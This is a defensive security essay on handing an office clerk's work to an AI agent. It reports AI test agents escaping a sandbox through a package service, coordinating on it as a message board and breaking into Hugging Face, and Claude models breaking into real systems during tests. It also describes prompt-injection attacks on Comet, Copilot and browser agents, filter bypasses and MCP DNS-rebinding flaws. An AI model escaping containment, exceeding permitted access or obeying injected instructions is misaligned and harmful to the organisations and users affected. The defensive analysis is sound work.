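OpenAI's guide offers three measures for judging which entries in a long inventory matter most. An agent's reachable surface is all the data and systems it can access, everything it can do there, and everywhere it can send information. Its effective blast radius is the damage it could still cause with all the company's controls working. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

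These numbers are invented to show how the measures work. The clerk has accounts in 14 applications, holds 120 permissions and can reach 40,000 documents. Over the past year the clerk has used 24 of those permissions, in 5 applications. Payments above $10,000 need a manager's approval, the bank limits payments from the account to $50,000 a day, and the manager reviews the week's payments on Friday evening. The clerk occasionally changes a supplier's bank details, after phoning the supplier.

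| Measure | Position handed over unchanged | After removing unused permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | 14 applications, 120 permissions, 40,000 documents, any email address | 5 applications, 24 permissions, 6,000 documents, any email address |
| Effective blast radius | Wrong payments of up to $50,000 a day; disclosure of any document, including salary budgets; deletion of supplier records | Wrong payments of up to $50,000 a day; disclosure of invoices, orders and supplier records |
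| Maximum completed effect | $250,000 in a stranger's account by Friday evening | $250,000 in a stranger's account by Friday evening |

Removing unused permissions cuts the clerk's permissions by 80% and the documents within reach by 85%, but the worst possible loss stays the same. That loss depends on permission to change bank details and make payments, and the clerk uses both. The $10,000 limit doesn't prevent it either, because the agent can make five payments a day without any of them going to the manager.

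To reduce the loss, the company has to give one of the decisions to someone else. If a colleague must confirm every change of bank details, the agent can still pay the wrong supplier or pay an invoice twice, but the money goes to a business the company knows, which will usually return it.

The confirmation has to cover every route to the same result. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measures an agent's authority by the outcomes it can bring about. It warns that one route to a protected result may require approval while another stays open. The study found that the coding agent OpenCode's Build and Plan modes gave it the same authority over outcomes, despite having different permissions. At the company, a colleague might confirm changes in the accounting system while the agent can still type a new account number into the bank's payment page.

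Approval of the final step may also come too late to prevent some harm. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, which a person approves before they go out. The approval controls whether the reply is sent, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them another way.

Some outcomes matter because they are hard to undo, even if little money is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and couldn't reverse the removal. An inventory entry reading "can book classes" would not have shown that risk.

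### How an inventory goes wrong

People get much of their access through groups and profiles, which bundle many permissions together. Cyera found that companies manage more than 80% of access to online business software through fixed profiles. Most organisations gave administrator rights in Salesforce, a customer database, to around 5% of users, but a few gave them to nearly 30%. If the clerk joined a project group two years ago and never left, the agent inherits access to whatever that group can open. A list of the permissions granted to the clerk by name will miss this access, so somebody has to check everything the account can do.

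Tokens can remain active after they are no longer needed. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Token Security paid for, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and agents that had outlived their purpose often kept their permissions and credentials. People can't rely on memory to find them all. BetaNews' *Identity and permissions present a major security challenge* cites 17 non-human identities, such as service accounts, for each human worker.

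There may also be agents that nobody registered. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of respondents had discovered, within a year, at least one agent or automated workflow that their security or IT staff hadn't known about. The Alliance contrasts this with the 68% who claimed good visibility, but the two figures may be compatible, because a company that monitors its systems well will discover more. A colleague may already have connected an assistant to the finance mailbox, in which case the clerk's agent would be sharing the mailbox with an unregistered agent.

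*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six government agencies from five countries, recommends a register of agents that staff regularly compare with the agents actually running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register. The guidance also describes a fictional procurement agent much like the clerk's. The organisation reviews the agent's broad access to finance, email and contracts only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. An inventory therefore has to include the agent's tools, and somebody has to repeat it when those tools change. OpenAI points out that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to write.

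Some permissions are harmless separately but dangerous together, and a list that rates each one separately won't show this. Reading confidential files and emailing people outside the company are both ordinary office work, but an agent that can do both can send the files out. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule from Meta that an agent shouldn't combine three things in one session: material from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate externally. They count everything the agent has had access to since the session began, because it keeps the information it has read after the permission ends.

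The clerk's agent breaks this rule in its normal work. It has to read invoices from strangers, see suppliers' bank details and make payments, so removing unused permissions won't separate the three. The company has to divide the work between agents that share very little, or have someone other than the agent approve an invoice before it is paid.

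## Check services that trust a network address

Removing permissions from the clerk's account makes no difference to a service that never checks the account. For example, the agent can read the whole purchase-order archive no matter how little the clerk's login allows. A list of permissions won't include such services, so the company has to look for them separately.

Local tool servers are a good place to start. These small programs let an agent do things such as search files or operate a browser. They often run on the same computer as the agent and listen at localhost, the address a computer uses to talk to itself. Many internal dashboards, which show sales figures or the state of machines, have no login because only people in the office could open them.

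Companies that rent computers from a cloud provider usually have metadata services, which give the programs on a rented machine their settings and sometimes temporary credentials. In its simplest form, a metadata service answers any request that comes from that machine. A package cache stores copies of software components so that computers inside the network can install them without each downloading them from the internet.

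The people who set up these services expected a known program to use them for a known job. An installer, for example, requests a component from the package cache, receives it and stops. An agent that can't finish its task might go on to look for other things the cache can do.

### How to find them

The company can list every program that listens for connections on the computer where the agent will run. It should note whether each one accepts connections only from that computer or from the whole network, because a tool server meant for one person may be open to everyone on the network by mistake.

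A tester then contacts each service the agent could reach, on that computer and on the network, and, without logging in, requests something harmless, such as an old purchase order. A service that supplies it relies on the network address. The tester has to work from the agent's computer because a service that refuses a request from elsewhere may still accept one from there. The test should use an ordinary program as well as a browser, because a browser may ask for permission before a website contacts the local network, but an agent's other tools won't.

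Some services require a login but still depend on the caller's network address. A configuration file may exempt the office's own addresses from the login, or every computer on the network may hold the same password. A shared password shows only that the caller is on the network, which the address already showed.

The tester should also record what each service can contact on a caller's behalf. If a package cache downloads missing components from the internet, computers without direct internet access may be able to reach the internet through it.

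### Six software kits and one rule

Most developers who build an MCP server use an official software kit for their programming language, which handles the connections while they add the tools. If the server listens at localhost and has no login, a stranger's web page can use DNS rebinding to run those tools through the visitor's browser.

The June 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires servers to validate the Origin header on all incoming connections to prevent DNS rebinding. It only recommends that servers require authentication and that those running locally accept connections only from the same computer. These recommendations use the word "should", which in technical standards allows exceptions for a good reason. The November revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) clarified that servers must answer an invalid Origin with code 403 ("forbidden").

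The official kits did not follow the rule. The TypeScript and Python kits each received a public security advisory on December 2, 2025. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) and *CVE-2025-66416* (2025), both kits had protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default. The Go kit didn't enable it by default either, according to *CVE-2026-34742 Detail* from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

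Reports of similar flaws in three more kits followed. NVD's *CVE-2026-35568 Detail* (2026) covers the Java kit, which did not check the Origin header. GCVE's *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026) describes this as "in violation of the MCP specification". NVD's *CVE-2026-42559 Detail* (2026) reports that the Rust kit did not check the Host header, and NVD's *CVE-2026-63118 Detail* (2026) reports that the Ruby kit checked neither header.

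| Kit | Identifier and date | Default before the fix | Condition for exposure | Severity (out of 10) | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414, December 2, 2025 | Protection off | Web-based server on localhost without authentication | 7.6, high | 1.24.0 |
| Python | CVE-2025-66416, December 2, 2025 | Protection off | Web-based server on localhost without authentication | 7.6, high | 1.23.0 |
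| Go | CVE-2026-34742, April 2, 2026 | Protection off | Web-based server on localhost without authentication | 7.6, high | 1.4.0 |
| Java | CVE-2026-35568, April 7, 2026 | No Origin check | Server on the user's computer or private network, unless its web framework checks Origin | 7.6, high | 1.0.0 |
| Rust | CVE-2026-42559, May 14, 2026 | No Host check | Web-based server on the user's computer or private network | 8.8, high (older scale) | 1.4.0 |
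| Ruby | CVE-2026-63118, July 29, 2026 | No Host or Origin check | Web-based server on the user's computer | 6.9, medium | 0.23.0 |

The Rust flaw looks the worst, but its score in OSV's *CVE-2026-42559* (2026) uses an older version of the severity scale. The TypeScript flaw scores 8.1 on that version and 7.6 on the newer one, which Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) used in *CVE-2025-66414* (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) also gives the Python flaw 7.6. The Ruby flaw scores lower partly because it was judged unable to alter anything on the server. That judgement is odd, because the flaw lets a stranger use the server's tools, including any that change supplier records.

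### Why the written rule failed

Developers left the protection off because they didn't want to break software that already worked. In *Implement DNS Rebinding Protections per spec*, the developer ddworken proposed adding it to the TypeScript kit, off by default, and strongly encouraging people to use it. A new check that is on by default breaks some people's software the same day, and they complain, whereas leaving it off causes no visible trouble until an attack, whose victim has probably never heard of the setting.

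The worry about breaking things was reasonable. After the Go kit turned on its protection, a developer reported in GitHub's *DNS rebinding protection* that a private name they had set up for their own computer no longer worked. One project runs its server in containers, isolated packages of software that often sit behind other servers. The kit refused legitimate requests because they carried unfamiliar host names, so the project has an automated test, listed on Glama, to confirm that the protection stays off.

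The same worry can weaken a fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) describes a critical flaw, rated 9.4, in an MCP server. The server's developers added a list of allowed hosts in version 0.25.0, but the list allows every host by default so that existing installations keep working. The server only prints a warning at startup.

The rule's wording may have made it easier to ignore. It applied to "servers", which people usually build from a kit. Kit makers could expect each developer to turn the check on, while developers could assume that an official kit already followed the official specification. Authentication would have protected users even without the check, but the specification had made it optional.

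The first two advisories did not lead to a quick repair everywhere. The Ruby advisory came almost eight months later. A GitHub discussion shows developers reviewing lists of allowed hosts and origins for the Java kit in June 2025, ten months before that kit's advisory. Other developers made the same mistake. Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent operate a browser, lacked an Origin check before version 0.0.40, according to GitLab's *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server vulnerable to DNS Rebinding Attack*. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026) described the flaw in mcp-go, a separate Go library. Servers built with it had exposed their tools "on the assumption that only local software could connect".

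The new defaults don't cover every server, so a version number doesn't prove that a server is protected. The Python kit turns protection on automatically only if the developer sets the server to listen on localhost. If the server listens on the whole office network, its owner has to supply a list of allowed hosts. In the TypeScript kit, developers with a custom setup have to add the check themselves.

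A tool on the agent's own computer may not need a network address. The agent's software can start the tool server and exchange text with it directly, an arrangement called stdio. The TypeScript and Python flaws don't affect servers that use stdio.

### How a package service became a way out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a restricted environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were taking a test of hacking ability and were looking for the answers.

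The test environment had no direct internet access, so OpenAI gave agents an internal package service for installing software. Many test jobs used the same credential for it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had begun using the service for other things by May. One agent couldn't find a file it needed and left a note on the service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The agents did this with the credential OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a software flaw.

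The service could contact outside websites to fetch software. The agents lacked that network access, but they used flaws to make the service contact other sites for them, which made it a confused deputy.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this several times before they understood it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access |
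| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual network activity. Responders trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After the package service fails, another alert leads responders to discover that agents have administrator control of it. They take it offline |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI rebuilds the service, removes the shared credential from new jobs and blocks the flawed functions |
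| July 7–8 | Hacking tests resume, and agents reach the internet through the service again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A further alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds the link, informs Hugging Face and begins to shut down the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

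The June 27 alert worked, and the responders correctly identified the source as a test that OpenAI was running. This may have reassured them, since they would probably have treated the same activity from an unknown computer as an intrusion. Hugging Face, which had no such reason for reassurance, described an attack by an autonomous agent system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), although it did not yet know which model was behind it.

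The repairs of July 5 and 6 dealt with the credential and the known flaws, but agents could still reach a service that could contact the outside world. Within three days, agents found another way through it. Some of the service's contents also needed no login. On July 19, agents using a different model regained administrator control with material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache anyone could read.

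After July 20, OpenAI removed the package service from the environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections from its test jobs. It is now limiting outgoing access across its research systems to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached internet service that some jobs need. Separate firewalls enforce these limits, and other controls are meant to stop jobs from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining supporting services.

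When its monitoring of the models' written reasoning leads to an urgent alert, it now also expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An office agent is much less likely to behave this way. The main model was a research prototype trained to be persistent, and the agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's standard coding set-up could cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. The tests also made this behavior more likely, because 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. But the clerk's agent may also face an impossible task, such as finding a purchase order that nobody filed, and the company's shared services may be no better protected than OpenAI's were.

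### Repairs, in order

The company should first require authentication on every service the agent can reach. This would have protected the TypeScript, Python and Go servers even with their other protection off, because their flaws affect only servers without authentication.

The extra work is mostly administrative, because somebody has to issue, renew and cancel a credential for each program that uses a service. Old equipment may not support logins, so the company may have to put a server in front of it to check them, and block every other route to the equipment. To find out whether the repair works, the tester uses the agent's computer to try the service again without logging in. The service should reject that attempt, and it should also reject the manufacturer's default password.

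Host and Origin checks come next and often require only an update, but someone has to keep the list of allowed names accurate or legitimate requests will fail. The tester sends one request with a host name that isn't on the list and another with a foreign origin. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the Python kit returns code 421 for a wrong host and 403 for a wrong origin. Model Context Protocol's *middleware/hostHeaderValidation* describes a 403 for a wrong host in the TypeScript kit. The tester should also confirm that an ordinary request succeeds, because a server that refuses everything would pass the first two tests.

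These checks can't replace authentication, because an agent that writes its own requests can put any name in the headers.

The company should then replace shared credentials with a separate one for each agent or job. It will have more credentials to track and will probably need software to manage them. The tester can pick a request from the service's log and ask which agent sent it and for which task. If nobody can answer, the credential is still shared or the log records too little. The tester can also cancel one agent's credential and confirm that only that agent loses access.

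Indirect routes take the most effort to close. The agent's computer should reach only the services its work requires, and those services should contact only approved destinations. A package cache can hold a fixed set of components that staff have already downloaded. The agent will sometimes have to wait for someone to add a missing component, and the stored components will go out of date unless somebody updates them.

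To check these limits, the company can put a harmless test page on a server outside its network. A tester at the agent's computer tries to reach the page directly and then through each service the agent may use. If the page's log shows a visit, the agent can still reach servers outside the network. The company should repeat the test regularly, because OpenAI warns that apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

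## Check services that trust a logged-in session

A login requirement keeps the agent out of the purchase-order archive if it has no account there. The bank's website also requires a login, but the agent is working in the clerk's browser, which has been logged in since this morning. Until that session ends, the bank treats the agent's clicks as instructions from the clerk.

Browser agents read pages, click and type much as a person does. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are full browsers with a built-in agent. Other agents work inside a mailbox or a suite of office programs. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, can read the emails and files the logged-in employee can open.

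### How an agent carries information between sites

The same-origin policy stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, but it lets a person copy an account number out of an email and paste it into a payment form. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the policy permits this because the user knows about the transfer and has chosen to make it.

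An agent also moves information between sites without anyone having to look at it. It keeps what it read on one site in its history when it opens the next, so an email it read can affect what it types at the bank, and it can include a bank balance in an email.

CSRF tokens and SameSite cookies don't catch this, because the agent uses the bank's real page in the clerk's own browser and the request doesn't come from another site. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, University of Washington, 2026) concludes that when an agent controls the browser, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

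Information can leak even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues built pages that displayed another site, such as an email account, in a frame. They asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box on it. The agent copied private data from the frame into the box in every run, with all three models they tried. The instruction made this likely, and many sensitive sites block other sites from framing them. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited two harmless sites one after the other.

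### Flaws in Comet and Copilot

In August 2025, the browser company Brave disclosed a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's browser. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reports that Comet passed a page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request. It shows that when a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, a comment on that page could make Comet collect the user's email address, read a one-time login code in the user's Gmail and post both publicly. A stranger could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

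Perplexity released a fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. A later version passed Brave's tests, so Brave published its findings, then discovered that the problem still wasn't fully solved. Brave was developing a competing agent and stood to gain from the publicity. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw, and Brave later found similar ones in other products. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes a later Brave post that calls the problem "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers".

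EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, required even less from the user. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot might retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer could then send confidential data out of the company without the employee clicking anything, because the program displaying the answer loaded some content automatically.

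Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, another for outside links and a list of approved addresses, but researchers at Aim Security got past all three in the EchoLeak attack. A Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch outside content on request, the same weakness that let OpenAI's test agents reach the internet through a package service. The researchers demonstrated the theft, but there is no evidence that anyone used it against a real company, so Reddy and Gujral go a little far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product.

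The third flaw affected agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. According to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), Capsule Security found that strangers could use public forms to extract company data from these agents and from agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists its severity as 7.5 out of 10. Microsoft had released the fix a week earlier, according to *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*.

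| Product | What a stranger could obtain | Fix | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | The user's email address and a login code | First attempt July 27, 2025; still incomplete after August 20 | August 20, 2025 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711) | Emails and files within Copilot's reach | May 2025, on Microsoft's servers | June 11, 2025 |
| Copilot Studio (CVE-2026-21520) | Company data within the agent's reach | January 15, 2026 | Official record January 22, 2026; details in April |

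SC Media's commentary points out that the Copilot Studio patch closed one path for data but left the underlying confusion in place. Later events support this. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports another leak that Microsoft has patched. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one that Microsoft patched in August 2026, in which a specially made link could extract a user's data. Companies should install these patches, but they can't assume that a fully patched agent will ignore a stranger's instructions. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) sensibly recommends limiting an agent's ability to send anything out while it works on outside material.

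### How often browser agents fail

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers in January and February 2026 and demonstrated cross-site data theft in Atlas. Comet, Claude for Chrome, and Chrome with Gemini also gave their agents enough access for such a theft if a prompt injection got past the model. Brave, Edge, and Firefox gave their agents less access, which made the browsers safer but limited what the agents could do.

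OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That is fair if the model's resistance to such attacks counts as a security barrier. But browsers used to enforce this separation with a fixed rule, and these products rely on a model's judgement instead.

Wang and colleagues measured how often that judgement fails. They built imitation websites with invented private data and gave each agent two chores, first on a private page, such as an email account, and then on a public page, such as a Reddit discussion. The public page contained a stranger's instruction to reveal the private data. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the instruction asked for.

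Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%), including 9 of the 15 that began on a banking page and 12 of the 15 that began in an email account. Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked it in 92 of 150 (61%). The researchers wrote the instructions for these tests by hand. On the open-source browsers, they also used a program that refined the wording after each attempt, which generally raised the leak rate.

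Developers' own tests can produce far better results. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that prompt injection in a browser had a 1.29% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6, down from 49.36% against Sonnet 4.5. Yet Sonnet 4.6 leaked data in 61% of runs inside Comet. The two tests used different attacks and different software around the model, so their results don't contradict each other. Newer models have since replaced all of these. But a company choosing a browser agent should ask for test results from the product it will use, because a model's good score may not carry over to that product.

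Filters that look for injected text aren't reliable either. Wang and colleagues tested five of them on contaminated and clean pages. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages in any category, but it flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones. An accounts department would probably switch off a filter that raised a false alarm on every fourth email. Another filter, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the contaminated pages.

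### Find the open sessions, then limit them

The company first needs to know which sessions the agent will inherit. A tester can use the agent's browser to open every service on the inventory and note which ones don't ask for a password. The test should include services the clerk hasn't opened that day, because many companies use single sign-on, in which one login opens many services. For each service that opens without a password, the tester notes which actions require a fresh password or a confirmation on another device, and which rely on the session alone.

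**Browsing while logged out** removes the problem for tasks that don't need an account. The agent gets a browser with no cookies, saved passwords or other means of logging in. A stranger's text can still mislead the agent, but the agent has no account to misuse. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and two European institutes, makes the same point about a shopping site, where a click before login can't use the customer's account. This would suit an agent that looks up a new supplier's address or compares public prices. It doesn't protect services that trust the network, such as the purchase-order archive, and an agent can't pay through the bank this way.

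**A separate browser profile** keeps its own cookies, history and saved passwords. The company can log the agent's profile in to only the services its task requires, so the agent can't reach the clerk's travel account or personal email. Chaikin and Sahib recommend a similar separation between agentic and ordinary browsing, partly so that nobody accidentally starts an agent in a browser full of open sessions. A separate profile is easy to set up, but the sites logged in within it are still exposed to one another.

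**Limits on sites** apply this idea to each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design. For every task, Chrome keeps a list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component decides which sites are relevant, and it doesn't read web pages, so text on a page can't influence it directly. Chrome hides unrelated sites' frames from the agent, which would prevent the accidental leak in Wang's test. Another model, which also receives no page content, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can block it.

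Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the sites the agent could both read and change. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner still found the conditions for a cross-site attack in Chrome a few weeks later. Parker publishes no success rates, so it is hard to tell how much the design helps.

Limits by site also fail to stop attacks within a single site. In one of Zverev's tests, a private message on a mock social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. A defence that checked only for transfers between sites wasn't triggered, because the address and the profile were on the same site, and the agent disclosed the address in all 25 runs.

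**Confirmation** requires a person to approve certain steps. Chrome's agent asks before it opens a banking or medical site, which it identifies from a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password. It also "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment or message. The wording is hedged because software has to recognise which clicks would take one of these actions, and a button marked "Continue" may place an order.

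Wang's team took a simpler approach with SOPGuard, which asks the user whenever the agent is about to type information from one site into another. In their tests, it cut leaks to zero, increased running time by 2% to 6%, and did not measurably change how many tasks the agent completed.

A request for a person's approval has to appear somewhere the agent can't answer it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (October 2026) found that text on a page can lead browser agents to authorise access that the user's task never mentioned. A click on a website's own "Allow" button is therefore weak evidence that a person agreed, and the access it grants may outlast the session. The paper also cites an experiment that submitted the same action under a broad credential and a narrow one, and whether the action went through depended on the credential. A bank login that can only prepare payments would therefore limit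 the damage even after a prompt injection succeeds.

### What stronger protection costs

Zverev and colleagues compared several defences on 28 mock websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They made the harsh assumption that once an attacker's instruction reached the model, the attacker could choose the agent's next actions. The attack rates therefore measure how much the surrounding software blocks when the model offers no resistance, not how often current models follow an attacker's instructions.

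SPIDES relies on labels that website owners add to parts of a page to mark private information and text from strangers. It hides both from the main model, which can request access to them. After the model reads a stranger's text, it needs approval before clicking anything on a site where the user may have an account. An earlier system, UCM, also hides strangers' text but can pass the main model simple values from it, such as a number.

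| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, across five models | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SOPGuard's result is compatible with the zero that Wang's team reported, because Wang's team tested only leaks between sites. Zverev's test also included attacks within one site and harmful actions that involve no copied data, such as an unwanted purchase.

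The effect of SPIDES on task completion depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 91.1% of tasks without a defence and 86.1% with SPIDES. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 58.2% to 67.1%, because hiding passwords and similar material avoided some refusals by its provider's safety filters. SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost per task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

SPIDES also required more user approvals, at 1.84 per completed task compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed a user who always tells a safe request from a dangerous one, but real people get tired of prompts. The labels are a bigger obstacle for the clerk's company, because it could add them to its own accounting system but can't make the bank or the email provider do the same.

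### The mailbox and the bank

The clerk's agent can't work logged out, because it has to read emails from suppliers and pay through the bank's website. A separate profile with only those two sessions is an improvement, but it still gives the agent the combination of access that can lose the most money.

Limiting what the agent can do on each site helps with part of this. The company could let the agent read the mailbox but not send from it, and let it click and type only on the bank's site. The agent then couldn't email the company's balances to a stranger. But it still needs information from the mailbox to pay invoices at the bank, so a stranger could email an instruction to pay, and the agent could follow it without breaking either limit.

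It would be safer to split the job so that whatever reads the emails can't reach the bank:

1. An agent in a profile with only the mailbox reads each invoice and fills in a fixed form with the supplier number, order number, invoice number, amount and due date. The form has no space for comments.
2. Ordinary software compares the form with the purchase order and rejects any invoice that doesn't match or that the company has already paid. It takes the bank account number from the supplier's record and ignores any number in the email.
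3. A second agent, in a profile with only the bank, prepares the payment from the checked form. It never receives the email.
4. The manager confirms the payee and the amount on a phone that neither agent can use.

The last two steps follow the advice in SC Media to let an agent draft an important change and have something else carry it out.

The fixed form is not enough without the check in the second step. UCM blocked all 50 attacks that relied on giving the agent instructions. But it failed against 43% to 63% of the attacks that used false data, because a wrong number can change what an agent does without containing any instruction. The test had only six false-data attacks, so these percentages are rough. An invoice for $9,000 against an order for $900 would fit the form, and only comparing it with the order would stop it.

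With all four steps in place, a false invoice can at worst get a real supplier paid for something the company ordered. This depends on the supplier records being correct, so a colleague still has to phone the supplier before anyone changes a bank account number.

The company gives up some convenience. The first agent can't tell a supplier whether a payment has gone out, because it has no access to the bank. Electricity bills and other invoices without a purchase order have to go to a person. The manager, who used to approve only payments above $10,000, now confirms every one. The company could, however, group a day's payments to known suppliers into one request that lists each payee and amount.

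The second agent may be unnecessary, because the form it receives leaves nothing to interpret and many banks accept a file of payments from ordinary accounting software. If this bank does, the company can send its payments that way, without an agent logged in to the bank.

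## Check procedures that rely on human judgement, pace and accountability

Even when two agents split the payment job, people still have to phone suppliers about new bank details and confirm each payment. Most companies depend on many controls like these and have written down few of them. The controls work because the person doing the job notices things, takes time, asks when in doubt and has something to lose.

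| What the procedure takes for granted | Where companies rely on it | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will notice an odd request | Help desks, payment approval, code review by a second person | Odd requests go through, and approvers hardly ever refuse |
| People work at human speed | Rate limits, weekly reviews | The agent finishes a whole batch before anyone looks at it |
| People stop when they are unsure | Rules about referring unusual cases, freezes on changes | Work continues after an error or past a stated limit |
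| People fear the consequences | Insider-risk programmes, which look for staff who may misuse their access | The same breach happens again after a correction |
| The person named in the log did it | Audit trails, signatures | The person named can't explain the entry |

To find these controls, the company can ask the clerk about the last few things they questioned or refused, then check whether the software would have blocked each one. If it wouldn't have, the clerk was the control, and replacing the clerk with the agent removes that control.

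### Noticing an odd request

A help desk that resets passwords has to judge whether the person asking owns the account. In March 2026, Meta announced that an AI support assistant would handle such requests across Facebook and Instagram, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Strangers then used it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. According to Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on April 17, was discovered on May 31, and affected 20,225 people. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and a senior official of the US Space Force.

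The system did not check that the email address supplied for a password reset matched the one already on the account. Meta said the assistant had worked as intended and blamed a bug in separate code, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*. Meta also warned that its count of 20,225 might be too high, because it may include owners recovering their own accounts.

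Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the reset links, reset the affected passwords and put the accounts through a security check. It also removed the faulty code and began examining its other chatbots, as This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports.

Meta may be right that the bug was outside the assistant, but a human support worker might still have questioned why the reset link was going to an unfamiliar address. If Meta's old procedure relied on workers raising such questions, testing whether the assistant "worked as intended" would not have shown that this check was gone.

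Human support staff aren't a very good control either. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security that people also trick them into giving away accounts. But the next caller may get a more suspicious worker, whereas anyone who hears about a weakness in an automated assistant can exploit it. The breach averaged about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days before Meta discovered it, though much of the activity may have come at the end, when instructions were spreading on Telegram. Some victims told 404 Media that they couldn't reach a human, which removed another chance for somebody to notice.

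The attack failed on accounts with two-factor authentication because the assistant had no control over that check, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

At the clerk's company, the closest equivalent is an email asking for a change to a supplier's bank details. The accounting system should block the change until a colleague has phoned the number already on file, not the one in the email, and recorded the call from an account the agent can't use. The company can test this by setting up a fictitious supplier and sending the agent a change request that an experienced clerk would question. If the new account number ends up in the supplier's record, the company was relying on the clerk's judgement alone to stop such changes.

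### Stopping when unsure

Noticing something odd only helps if the person then stops. Four incidents in Anthropic's security tests show how badly this safeguard can fail with an agent. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into practice computers to find hidden information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, so nothing enforced that boundary. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

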